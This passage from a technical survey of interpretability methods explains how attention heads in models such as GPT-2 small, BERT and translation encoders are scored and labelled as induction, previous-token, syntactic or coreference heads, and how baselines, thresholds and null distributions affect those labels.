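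Scoring heads by their attention to the correct position also gave a clearer result. The paper examines the shared set of heads that an automated search selects as important for copying both rare and common tokens. Heads with the duplicate-based label were over-represented in this set in the three largest models. Heads that attend to D were over-represented in all four models above 70 million parameters, and in the largest model all 25 of them were in the set. Their weights were also better aligned with the output of earlier previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers, as the standard account of induction predicts.

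### Scores for GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed four of these scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 12 layers. They averaged each score over 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens written out twice. They drew the tokens from only the first 20,000 entries of the vocabulary because later entries tend to be rarer. Their code builds on a demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting transformers. In the table, L4H11 means head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero.

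| Rank | Self | Duplicate token | Previous token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3 0.966 | L0H5 0.703 | L4H11 0.988 | L5H1 0.936 |
| 2 | L0H1 0.918 | L3H0 0.660 | L3H7 0.533 | L5H5 0.927 |
| 3 | L1H11 0.900 | L0H1 0.133 | L6H8 0.490 | L6H9 0.925 |
| 4 | L0H4 0.826 | L7H1 0.045 | L2H2 0.485 | L7H10 0.914 |
| 5 | L0H5 0.639 | L5H10 0.042 | L5H6 0.422 | L7H2 0.849 |
| 6 | L4H7 0.358 | L7H2 0.039 | L3H2 0.408 | L10H1 0.474 |
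| 10 | L3H0 0.163 | L9H0 0.023 | L3H6 0.330 | L10H7 0.367 |

The scores fall off differently in each class. Two heads stand out on the duplicate-token score, a third scores a fifth as much, and the rest are close to zero. Five induction heads score above 0.84 and the sixth scores 0.47, so any threshold between those values selects the same five. Only L4H11 attends to the previous token almost without exception. The previous-token scores below it decline slowly, with no natural place for a threshold. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled all of the top ten as previous-token heads, down to a score of 0.330.

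The columns are more informative together than separately. L0H5 appears under both self and duplicate-token attention. In the second copy it puts 0.703 of its attention on the earlier occurrence, which leaves at most 0.297 for the current token. To reach a self score of 0.639 over the whole sequence, it must put at least 0.98 on the current token in the first copy. The head therefore seems to attend to any token identical to the current one, including the current token itself. In the first copy only the current token matches, and in the second the head divides its attention about 70 to 30 between the earlier occurrence and the current token. A head that split its attention equally between the two would score only 0.50 on duplicates, even if it attended only to matching tokens. L3H0 has a similar duplicate-token score but puts at most a third of its attention on the current token in the first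 copy, so it is a more specific detector of earlier occurrences.

A high self score means that a head moves little information between positions and mostly transforms what is already there. Yamagiwa and colleagues first noticed L4H7 because its weights overlap unusually strongly with those of many earlier and later heads, and then found that it attends to its own position. They suggest that it relays information from earlier layers to later ones, but note that the residual stream already does this, so the head's own contribution has yet to be shown.

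These scores can be compared with labels that researchers assigned by other means. Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled heads in GPT-2 small by intervening on them while the model predicted who receives something in a sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues' scoring procedure. Of the ten heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as duplicate-token, previous-token or induction heads, seven are in the top ten for their class. The other three are the induction heads L5H8 and L5H9 and the duplicate-token head L0H10. Wang and colleagues' plot of duplicate-token scores showed a low value for L0H10 and a high one for L0H5, which they did not label. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 with L0H5.

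*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* keeps L0H10 as a duplicate-token head and adds L0H2 after inspecting its attention. Both must score below 0.023 on the random sequences, since neither reaches the top ten. The paper also names L2H5, L2H3 and L1H0 as previous-token heads that feed into the induction heads, but only L2H5 is on the random-token list. The paper uses ordinary text, which may explain the difference, but nobody appears to have scored these heads on both kinds of input with the same code. Until someone does, any label taken from these lists should be reported with the type of input used to produce it.

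### Mean weight or largest weight

An alternative to averaging the weights is to measure the share of rows in which the target position gets the largest weight. A head counts as positional if this share is high enough for some fixed distance. The two criteria can rank heads in opposite orders, as in this invented case with four rows.

| Row | Head P: previous token | Head P: largest other | Head Q: previous token | Head Q: largest other |
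|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Head Q has the higher mean, 0.55 against 0.40, but the previous token gets the largest weight in every row of head P and in only half the rows of head Q. Head P still takes most of its information from other tokens. Head Q attends to the previous token almost completely or hardly at all, which suggests that its attention to that token depends on something in the text.

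A very high mean is enough to show that the target usually gets the largest weight. Any weight above 0.5 must be the largest in its row, so a head with mean m gives the target the largest weight in at least a fraction 2m − 1 of the rows. For L4H11, with a mean of 0.988, that is at least 97.6 per cent. For L3H7, with a mean of 0.533, the lower bound is under 7 per cent, and the true share could be anywhere between that and 100 per cent. Most of the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small have means in this middle range, so we can't tell from their means whether they resemble head P or head Q.

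Counting only the largest weight can miss strong previous-token attention. If a head puts 0.45 of its attention on the first token of the text and 0.40 on the previous token in every row, its share is close to zero, although its previous-token attention is as strong as head P's. The count is most useful for sorting individual tokens. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses it this way in a two-layer attention-only model, checking whether a head's largest weight falls on the earlier B when the next token completes a repeated pair A B. This check and a similar rule for previous-token heads picked out the same two previous-token heads and two induction heads as the mean scores of Olsson and colleagues. They also show on which tokens each head behaves as its label implies.

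### Matching a pattern against a template

The same code can compute all of these scores if the researcher first defines a template, which is a table the same size as the attention pattern, with ones where an ideal head would attend and zeros elsewhere. For a duplicate-token head, the ones mark earlier occurrences of the same token. Shifting them one column to the right gives the template for an induction head. The code finds the repeated tokens itself, so the method also works on ordinary text.

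One way to measure the match is to multiply the pattern by the template, entry by entry, and divide the sum by all the attention in the pattern. This gives the fraction of attention that falls on the targets. Another measure takes the absolute difference between pattern and template, sums it over each row, and subtracts the average row sum from one. If a row has a single target with weight w, the difference is (1 − w) at the target and another (1 − w) spread over the other positions, so the result for that row is 2w − 1. When every row has a single target, the second measure ranks heads in the same order as the first, but it runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the two need different thresholds.

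A previous-token score can depend more on which attention the calculation excludes than on the choice of measure. In the pattern for "The cat sat down" given earlier, the mean previous-token weight was 0.80. The fraction of all attention that falls on previous-token targets is lower, at 2.40 / 4 = 0.60, because the first row has no previous token but still adds one unit to the total. Excluding attention to the first token, a common precaution against attention sinks, raises the fraction to 1.50 / 1.75 = 0.86, but it also discards the 0.90 from "cat" to "The", which was a correct match. Excluding attention to the current token as well gives 1.50 / 1.55 = 0.97.

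## Testing heads against grammatical and coreference annotations

Random tokens have no grammar, so they can't reveal a head that attends from objects to their verbs or from pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Finding such heads requires real text in which a linguist or a parsing program has marked the related words. These annotations determine which query-key pairs to score, whereas the pairs for the earlier scores were defined by a fixed distance or a repetition.

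### From an annotated sentence to an accuracy

A dependency relation connects a word to its parent, the word that it modifies or completes. Every word in a parsed sentence has one parent, except the root, usually the main verb, which has none. Linguists often call the parent the "head", a term unrelated to attention heads. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. In "The hungry dog chased its tail", "its" refers to the dog, so "the hungry dog" is the antecedent of "its". The table shows the dependency parse beside the words that a hypothetical attention head selects.

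| Word | Parent | Relation | Head's most-attended word | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | determiner | **dog** | hungry |
| hungry | dog | adjectival modifier | **dog** | **dog** |
| dog | chased | subject | hungry | **chased** |
| chased | none | root | – | – |
| its | tail | possessive | **tail** | **tail** |
| tail | chased | direct object | its | none |

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 heads of the base-sized BERT model in this way:

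1. Run the model on each sentence and record the attention patterns.
2. Merge tokens into words. For attention to a word that the tokenizer has split, add up the weights on its pieces. For attention from a split word, average the rows of its pieces. Each word's weights still sum to one.
3. For each word, find the other word that gets the largest weight.
4. Check whether it is the word that the annotation gives.
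5. For each relation, compute the fraction of correct choices.

If R is the set of pairs of a dependent c and its parent p that have a given relation, the accuracy of a head is

accuracy(R) = (1/|R|) Σ_{(c,p) in R} 1[argmax_{j≠c} A(c,j) = p]

where 1[…] equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. To test attention in the opposite direction, from parent to dependent, swap c and p.

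About 8 per cent of the words in Clark and colleagues' data consisted of several tokens, and merging those tokens can change which word receives the most attention. For example, if "tail" puts 0.30 and 0.25 of its attention on two pieces of "chased" and 0.35 on "its", the
most-attended token belongs to "its", but after merging the most-attended word is "chased", with 0.55.

The invented head finds three of the five parents, so its unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the fraction of words given the right parent regardless of grammatical relation, is 60 per cent. A rule that always picks the next word gets the same score, but the head gets the determiner right and the subject wrong, while the rule does the reverse.

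### The best heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues used newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard parsed corpus. For each relation, they compared the best head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance from the dependent. They used the distance that works best for that relation. An offset of −2 means two words to the left. Head 8-10 is head 10 in layer 8.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) and offset | Gain (points) |
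|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (−2) | 46.8 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (+1) | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (+1) | 42.0 |
| Object of preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (−2) | 41.7 |
| Clausal complement | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 (−2) | 36.4 |
| Clause marker ("that", "because") | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 (+2) | 36.2 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (+1) | 32.8 |
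| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (+1) | 13.0 |
| Auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 (+1) | 9.6 |
| Adverbial modifier | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 (+1) | 8.6 |
| Verb particle | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 (−1) | 7.7 |
| Adjectival modifier | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 (+1) | 7.3 |
| Preposition | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 (−1) | 4.9 |
| Noun compound | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (+1) | 0.2 |

No single head did well on all relations combined. The best, head 7-6, had an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 34.5 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for always choosing the next word.

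Comparing heads with the baseline changes which results look impressive. A head with 70 per cent accuracy on noun compounds such as "stock market" does no better than the next-word rule, while a head with less than 50 per cent accuracy on clausal complements does four times as well as the best offset. Where the baseline is already high, the gain in percentage points understates the improvement. The particle head gains only 7.7 points, but that removes 90 per cent of the rule's errors. The direct-object head removes 78 per cent of its baseline's errors, and the subject head removes 24 per cent.

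The annotation scheme also affects the score. In a phrase like "the company's profits", head 7-6 treats "'s" as the dependent, but the treebank marks "company". Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct. This seems reasonable, since the head follows the grammatical relation consistently, but they adjusted the scoring rule after looking at the head.

### Coreference

Fixed offsets work poorly for coreference because an antecedent can be many words away. Clark and colleagues instead compared BERT's heads with simple rules for picking an antecedent, on documents cut to 128 tokens. They counted a head as correct on an expression if the expression's main word attended most to the main word of one of its antecedents.

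| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Proper names (%) | Other nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rules for wording, number, gender and person | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The same-word rule is the most informative comparison because it does roughly what a duplicate-token head would do. Head 5-4 beats it by 17 points on pronouns and 18 on ordinary nouns, so matching identical words can't explain the head's accuracy. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head also matches synonyms. If anything, the comparison puts the head at a disadvantage, because it chooses among all the words in the text, while the rules choose only among expressions already marked as mentions.

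### Combining the heads

If different heads track different relations, a parser that reads all of them should do much better than one that reads a single head. Clark and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the attention weights as its input and leaves BERT unchanged. It gives the probability that word i is the parent of word j as

p(i|j) ∝ exp Σ_k [w_k A_k(i,j) + u_k A_k(j,i)]

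where k runs over the 144 heads, and training on parsed sentences sets the weights w_k and u_k. This probe reached a UAS of 61. A second version let the weight on each head depend on the two words, represented by GloVe vectors (word embeddings from an older method), so that it could rely on head 8-11 when one of the words was "the". It reached 77.

A parser that used only GloVe vectors and the distance between words reached 58, so the simple probe's 61 is weak evidence on its own. The 77 is stronger evidence, because the same probe reached only 30 when given attention from a BERT with mostly random weights. But the probe learned how to combine the heads from thousands of annotated sentences. Its success shows that the attention patterns contain enough information to recover much of the parse, but it doesn't show that BERT combines the heads in the same way.

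### Syntactic heads in translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) looked for syntactic heads in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They tested the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence with bidirectional attention. A parsing program supplied the annotations, so the heads' accuracies measure agreement with that program, including its mistakes.

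They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10 per cent higher than that of the best fixed offset. Which heads qualify depends on whether this means a relative increase or percentage points. For attention from adverbs to verbs in one English–Russian model, the best head scored 52 per cent and the best fixed offset 46, so the head qualifies only if the increase is relative. On either reading, no head could qualify for a relation like verb particles in BERT, where the best fixed offset scores above 91 per cent.

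The results for English–Russian depended heavily on the text used for training and testing.

| Attention | News and web text: best head / baseline (%) | Film subtitles: best head / baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb to object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |

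Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the subtitle model attends more to subjects because subtitles vary more in grammatical person. About half the subjects in subtitles are in the first or second person, against 9 per cent in the other corpus, and the model has to produce Russian verb forms that match. Subtitle sentences are also shorter, averaging 8 tokens instead of 24, which leaves fewer wrong words to attend to. But length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy from verb to object was lower for the subtitle model.

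To see which heads mattered for translation, Voita and colleagues put a gate on each encoder head and fine-tuned the encoder with a penalty on open gates. The subtitle model lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with 4 of its 48 encoder heads left. The other model stayed within 0.15 points of its original score with 10 heads left. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, they still covered all the functions the team had identified, including the syntactic ones. This links the labels to translation quality, but the fine-tuning also changed the heads. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track syntactic relations too.

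### No head that parses whole sentences

Picking each word's parent separately can produce an invalid parse. If "chased" is picked as the parent of "dog" and "dog" as the parent of "chased", the links form a loop. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) therefore also extracted a maximum spanning tree from each head, which is the set of links that connects all the words without loops and has the largest total attention weight. They tested the 384 heads in each of the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture and more training.

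Choosing the most-attended word gave results much like Clark and colleagues'. In uncased BERT, the best heads found 86.4 per cent of direct objects and 60.7 per cent of subjects, while always choosing the word at a fixed offset found about 40 per cent of each. For adjectives, the best head scored 84.0 per cent and the fixed offset 78.7 per cent. With random weights, BERT's best heads scored between 11 and 22 per cent on every relation.

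The spanning trees were only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour in a chain, even though Htut and colleagues gave the algorithm, but not the baseline, the correct root of every sentence. They concluded that BERT has heads that specialise in some relations but no single head that parses whole sentences well. This is compatible with the probe's UAS of 77, which came from combining heads, but it means that low scores for every individual head are poor evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. When Htut and colleagues selected each word's parent separately, RoBERTa was less accurate than BERT on nearly every relation, although it is generally the stronger model on language tasks. RoBERTa did better than BERT when they extracted trees.

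### The best head and the luck of selection

Reporting only the best-scoring head for each relation tends to overstate its accuracy, because heads can score well by luck. Clark and colleagues tested 144 heads in two directions, giving 288 candidates for each relation. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 45 per cent and their errors were independent, the best would score about 14 points too high by chance on 100 examples, 4.5 points on 1,000 and 1.4 on 10,000. Real heads make correlated errors, so the actual excess is smaller, but a gain of 0.2 points on noun compounds is no evidence of a specialist. The gain of 47 points on direct objects is far too large to come from selection on any corpus of reasonable size.

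Choosing the best of many heads can inflate accuracy, especially for rare relations. Every accuracy that Htut and colleagues report for clausal subjects ("What he said surprised her") is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that their corpus contains only 27 of them. They report that fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised this accuracy from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent. With 27 examples, that is a gain of four correct answers, and the best of 384 heads was chosen both times. Accuracy for adverbial clauses also rose, from 26.6 to 34.5 per cent, which makes the claimed improvement more credible. A simple remedy is to choose the head on one half of the corpus and report its accuracy on the other.

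### Which way the attention runs

In BERT, the best heads for every relation in the results table except objects of prepositions attend from the dependent to the parent. Clark and colleagues think this is because a dependent has only one parent, while a parent may have several dependents. When a verb attends to both its subject and its object, only one of them can be its most-attended word, so the head will miss at least one relation.

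Studies handle direction differently. Clark and colleagues and Voita and colleagues score each direction separately, while Htut and colleagues ignore direction when they compare a link with the annotation. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, take the larger of the two weights between each pair of words before choosing the parent. Suppose "tail" gives 0.5 of its attention to "its" and 0.3 to "chased", while it receives 0.2 from "its" and 0.6 from "chased". Scoring from dependent to parent selects "its", which is wrong. Chen and colleagues' rule selects "chased", the correct parent, because 0.6 is larger than 0.5. Accuracies from the two methods are not comparable, even on the same head and corpus.

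### Heads with several roles

The fixed-offset comparison shows whether a head does better than position alone, but it doesn't show whether the result is stable across sentences or how many roles a head has. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed one test for all roles. For each role they define the tokens that a head should attend to and compute

β = (mean weight on the target tokens) / (mean weight on all tokens)

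This is the head's selectivity, which equals one if attention is spread evenly. They compute β on 1,000 inputs and assign the role if a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects the hypothesis that the true mean of β is 3 or less. They chose 3 as the first whole number above the average β in their data, which was about 2.8.

The test guards against a sample mean that passes the threshold only because a few inputs have very high scores. Pande and colleagues show one such head, which averaged above 3 but failed the test. But the test still concerns the mean, so a head that performs a role intensely on only one sentence in ten can pass with enough inputs. The threshold is also easier to reach on longer inputs. Since the weights in each row sum to one, β is the number of tokens times the mean weight on the targets, so reaching 3 takes a mean weight of 0.15 on a 20-token input but only 0.025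 on a 120-token input.

In BERT models fine-tuned for four tasks, many heads had more than one role, and on average only 9 per cent had none. Depending on the task, 42 to 89 per cent of syntactic heads were also local heads, which attend to tokens at most two positions away. Heads for subjects tended to attend to following tokens and heads for direct objects to preceding ones, as expected from English word order.

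Pande and colleagues describe such heads as multi-skilled. A simpler explanation for much of the overlap is that attending to nearby words satisfies several definitions at once. Their test can't distinguish the two explanations because it compares a head with evenly spread attention, not with attention at the best fixed offset. A head that always attended to the next word would count as both local and syntactic in cases where that word was often the syntactic parent.

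### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen and colleagues asked whether a model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar. They trained BERT from scratch and tracked the UAS of its heads, using the same 1,000 documents to pick the best head for each relation and to score it. The UAS rose abruptly early in training, while the loss was falling steeply. Soon afterwards the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

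The order of events suggests that syntactic attention enables grammatical ability, but other changes could have caused both. Across training runs with different random seeds, moreover, models with more syntactic attention were not better at language. So Chen and colleagues intervened by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i,j)

The sum covers all dependents and their parents, and γ(i,j) is the largest weight that any head puts on the pair in one direction plus the largest in the other. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

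| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points and prevented the sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. This is better evidence than a correlation, but "necessary" is too strong, because the penalised model still chooses the right sentence two times out of three, compared with one in two for guessing. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Many dependents are next to their parents, so the penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general,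 which may cause some of the damage.

Rewarding syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse, so a higher attachment score does not indicate a better model. Penalizing it briefly early in training helped slightly, but the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes early on with another useful strategy, which the penalty gives the model time to learn.

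### Decoder-only models

The causal mask in decoder-only, GPT-style models lets an English verb attend to its subject but not the reverse. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts Chen and colleagues' score to these models by using the single attention weight that exists between each pair of words. Its accuracies would not be comparable with BERT's even if the heads had the same function, because only one of the two possible directions of attention is available for each pair.

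The choice of query position also needs more care. A decoder predicts a pronoun at the token before it, so attention from the pronoun itself comes too late to affect the choice of pronoun. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attention from the earlier position to test whether a model attends to a pronoun's antecedent when translating the pronoun.

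Specialist heads do appear in these models. Ryu and Lewis (2021) found four heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly" before "lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small model, one head put an average attention weight of 0.76 on that word. During training, the head's attention to the word rose roughly in step with the model's ability to distinguish the meanings.

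In these sentences the informative word always comes just before the noun, so a head that always attended to the previous token would be right every time. Rivière and Trott therefore compared each head's score with its average attention to the previous token. They also tested the heads on phrases such as "tense kind of atmosphere", where two words separate the pair, and on sentences in which a verb settles the meaning. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model did poorly on these variations, but several in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the right word. Ablating the selected heads made both models worse at telling meanings apart, especially the smaller one. A head can thus contribute to a task even if its attention depends largely on position.

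Maka and colleagues tested four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They forced individual heads to put 0.99 of their attention on a chosen word, such as the antecedent of a pronoun, and measured whether the model then picked the right translation more often. Forcing some heads improved the result for several relations. But a head's average attention to a relation did not reliably indicate how forcing that head would affect performance. They attribute this to redundancy among heads.

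*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) first replaces activations to find the components that influence which pronoun a model predicts, then inspects their attention. Two heads in layer 23 attended to the possible antecedents. This order avoids labelling heads that have no influence on the prediction, but it would miss a head whose contribution other heads can replace.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), the most direct test of syntactic labels in such models, compares interventions on syntax heads with interventions on random heads. Intervening on syntax heads had a significantly stronger effect on grammatical predictions by only one of the study's two measures. Disrupting the heads most closely associated with a relation still left syntactic information available to the model through other routes.

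## Setting baselines and thresholds for a head label

A pattern score varies continuously, but a label such as "induction head" either applies to a head or doesn't. To turn a score into a label, a researcher needs a baseline, which is the score of a head with no preference for the target, and a threshold, which is how far above the baseline a head must score. Published studies set both so differently that the same head can qualify for a label under one study's criteria but not another's.

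### Selectivity and the length of the input

Selectivity, the ratio of the attention on a target to an even share, appeared earlier as the β of Pande and colleagues. For an input of T tokens with k target positions, Xu defines it slightly differently, as

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (1/(T − k))

A weight of 0.2 on a single target is 0.2 × 255 = 51 times the even share among 256 tokens, but only 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 times among 20 tokens. β, which divides by the average over all T tokens, gives almost the same results, 51.2 and 4. With k targets, the numerator should be the mean weight per target, because a sum would give a head with even attention a selectivity of about k instead of 1.

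The table shows the weight on one target that a head needs to reach three thresholds.

| Tokens in the input | 2 times | 30 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.105 | impossible | impossible |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.118 | 0.196 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

No head can reach a selectivity of 30 on a 20-token input, while on 2,000 tokens a head reaches it with 1.5 per cent of its attention on the target. Such a head attends to the target much more than to the average token, but nearly all of its attention goes elsewhere. Raw weight and selectivity therefore measure different things, and a paper should report both, along with the input length.

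For prefix-matching scores, the even share averages about 0.014 when the repeated sequence has 50 tokens and 0.0007 when it has 1,000, the length Bajaj and colleagues use. A score of 0.3 is therefore 22 times the even share at 50 tokens and about 430 times at 1,000. The baseline can also differ within a study. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses 50 tokens but shortens the sequence to half the context window for models with small windows. A model with a 32-token window would get a 16-token sequence, which would make the even share three times as large.

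Xu's published values don't fit the stated formula, which cannot give more than 255 on 256 tokens. The preprint reports an induction selectivity of 681 and a previous-token selectivity of 98 million. Dividing by the average weight that the other positions actually received would produce such figures, because that average approaches zero as a head puts nearly all its attention on the target position. If Xu did this, a threshold of 50 corresponds to a weight of about 0.16 instead of 0.20. The two versions give similar values for weak heads.

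### Cut-offs in use

The simplest cut-off is a fixed weight, such as the 0.3 that *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses to describe the heads of Llama-3-8B. It is easy to interpret, and it allows for the possibility that no head in a model qualifies. It works best when there is a gap between high and low scores. In GPT-2 small, for example, cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.4 select the same two duplicate-token heads.

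Other studies label the k heads with the highest scores. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), on language models connected to a speech encoder, takes the top k by prefix matching, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) sets k to 50. This suits ablation experiments because it fixes the number of heads to remove, and researchers can remove the same number of random heads for comparison. But this method labels k heads in any model, even an untrained one, so the labels are no evidence that the model has any heads of that type.

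Comparisons between two top-k lists also depend on the cutoff. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* defines one group as the heads in the top 50 for speech but not in the top 50 for text. A head that ranks 50th on speech and 51st on text belongs to this group, although its two ranks are nearly the same. The choice of k also affected how many heads Feucht and colleagues found on both their token-copying and concept-copying lists. At small k, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b had more shared heads than the Llama models. If two rankings of n heads are unrelated, their top-k lists share k²/n heads on average, which is four for the top 64 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. Any reported overlap needs to be compared with this chance average.

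A threshold set at a percentile of the model's own heads selects a fixed fraction of them on each score, whatever the model has learned. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) labels a head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an induction head if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. About 51 of the 1,024 heads exceed each percentile, and seven exceed both, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. The paper uses this rule to argue that its ten "opinion heads", which respond to a user's stated opinion, are not induction heads. A stricter threshold makes this conclusion easier to reach, because fewer heads count as induction heads.

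### Null distributions

A null distribution is the range of scores heads get when the relation of interest is absent. Comparing heads against it can show that none deserves the label, which a percentile cutoff taken from the heads' own scores cannot do. Deciding what to randomise to produce this distribution is difficult.

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, tried three nulls for models trained on protein sequences, in which the tokens are amino acids. They kept only attention weights above 0.3 and measured what share of them linked amino acids that touch in the folded protein. In the model they studied most closely, the share was 44.7 per cent for the best head, whereas only 1.3 per cent of all amino-acid pairs touch. The first two nulls, a model with random weights and a model trained on shuffled sequences, produced no attention weights above 0.3, so there was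 nothing to compare. For the third, they shuffled each row of the real attention patterns, which keeps the row's weights but assigns them to random positions.

Randomly initialised networks are a much harder baseline to beat for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained classifiers to detect the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Classifiers on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of the network. By contrast, an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so beating an untrained model on an attention score shows little more than that training made the head attend unevenly.

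Xu's null keeps the attention pattern unchanged but measures attention to random positions instead of the one that induction predicts. Like row-shuffling, this tests whether a head prefers the target to an arbitrary position, but not why. On a sequence of the form filler, A B, filler, A, a head might attend to B because B differs from the filler. Replacing the last A with an unrelated token would remove the match but leave B in place, so a real induction head should lose its preference for B.

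### Testing many heads against many patterns

The "dead salmon" in that paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead fish while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Screening 144 heads for six patterns takes 864 tests. If no head had any preference, about 43 of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests.

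Vig and colleagues apply this correction with one test per head, but their results show its limits. For each of the 20 amino acids, the share of attention from the head that attends to it most exceeded the amino acid's background frequency, with p below 0.00001 after correction. For glutamine, however, that head put only 7.1 per cent of its attention on the amino acid, and the best head in the shuffled model put more. With enough data, even a tiny difference from the background becomes significant. The best of many heads also tends to exceed the background even in a shuffled model. Arginine makes up 5.2 per cent of the data, but the best head in the shuffled model put 8.4 per cent of its attention on it. The best head in the real model put 63.2 per cent on it, so the preference for arginine is clear. A researcher who reports the best head should compare it with the best head under the null.

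To turn a null into a p-value, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null draws. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads requires p below 0.00035 and therefore at least 2,879 draws. It takes fewer draws to record the highest score of any head in each randomised version of the model and compare every real head with those maxima. This accounts for the number of heads, so 20 draws are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level.

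Significance tests don't justify the threshold. Pande and colleagues require a mean β above 3 and describe no correction for testing many heads and roles. They found that only 1.8 per cent of their p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95, and took this as support for the threshold because the results were almost always clear. But with 1,000 inputs per head, the results are clear at nearly any threshold. If β has a standard deviation of 2 across inputs, a head with a mean of 3.2 gets a p-value of about 0.001 and one with a mean of 2.8 gets 0.999, even though the two heads behave almost identically.

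### The threshold sweep in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Xu compares thresholds by ablating the heads that pass each one. The method has three steps:

1. Collect each head's outputs at the query position over 2,000 inputs, and compute the singular values σ_i of the resulting matrix, which measure how widely the outputs spread in different directions. With p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j², the participation ratio is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i). It is close to 1 if the output always points the same way. Adding up the excess over 1 across training, on a logarithmic scale of tokens seen, gives a ranking of heads.
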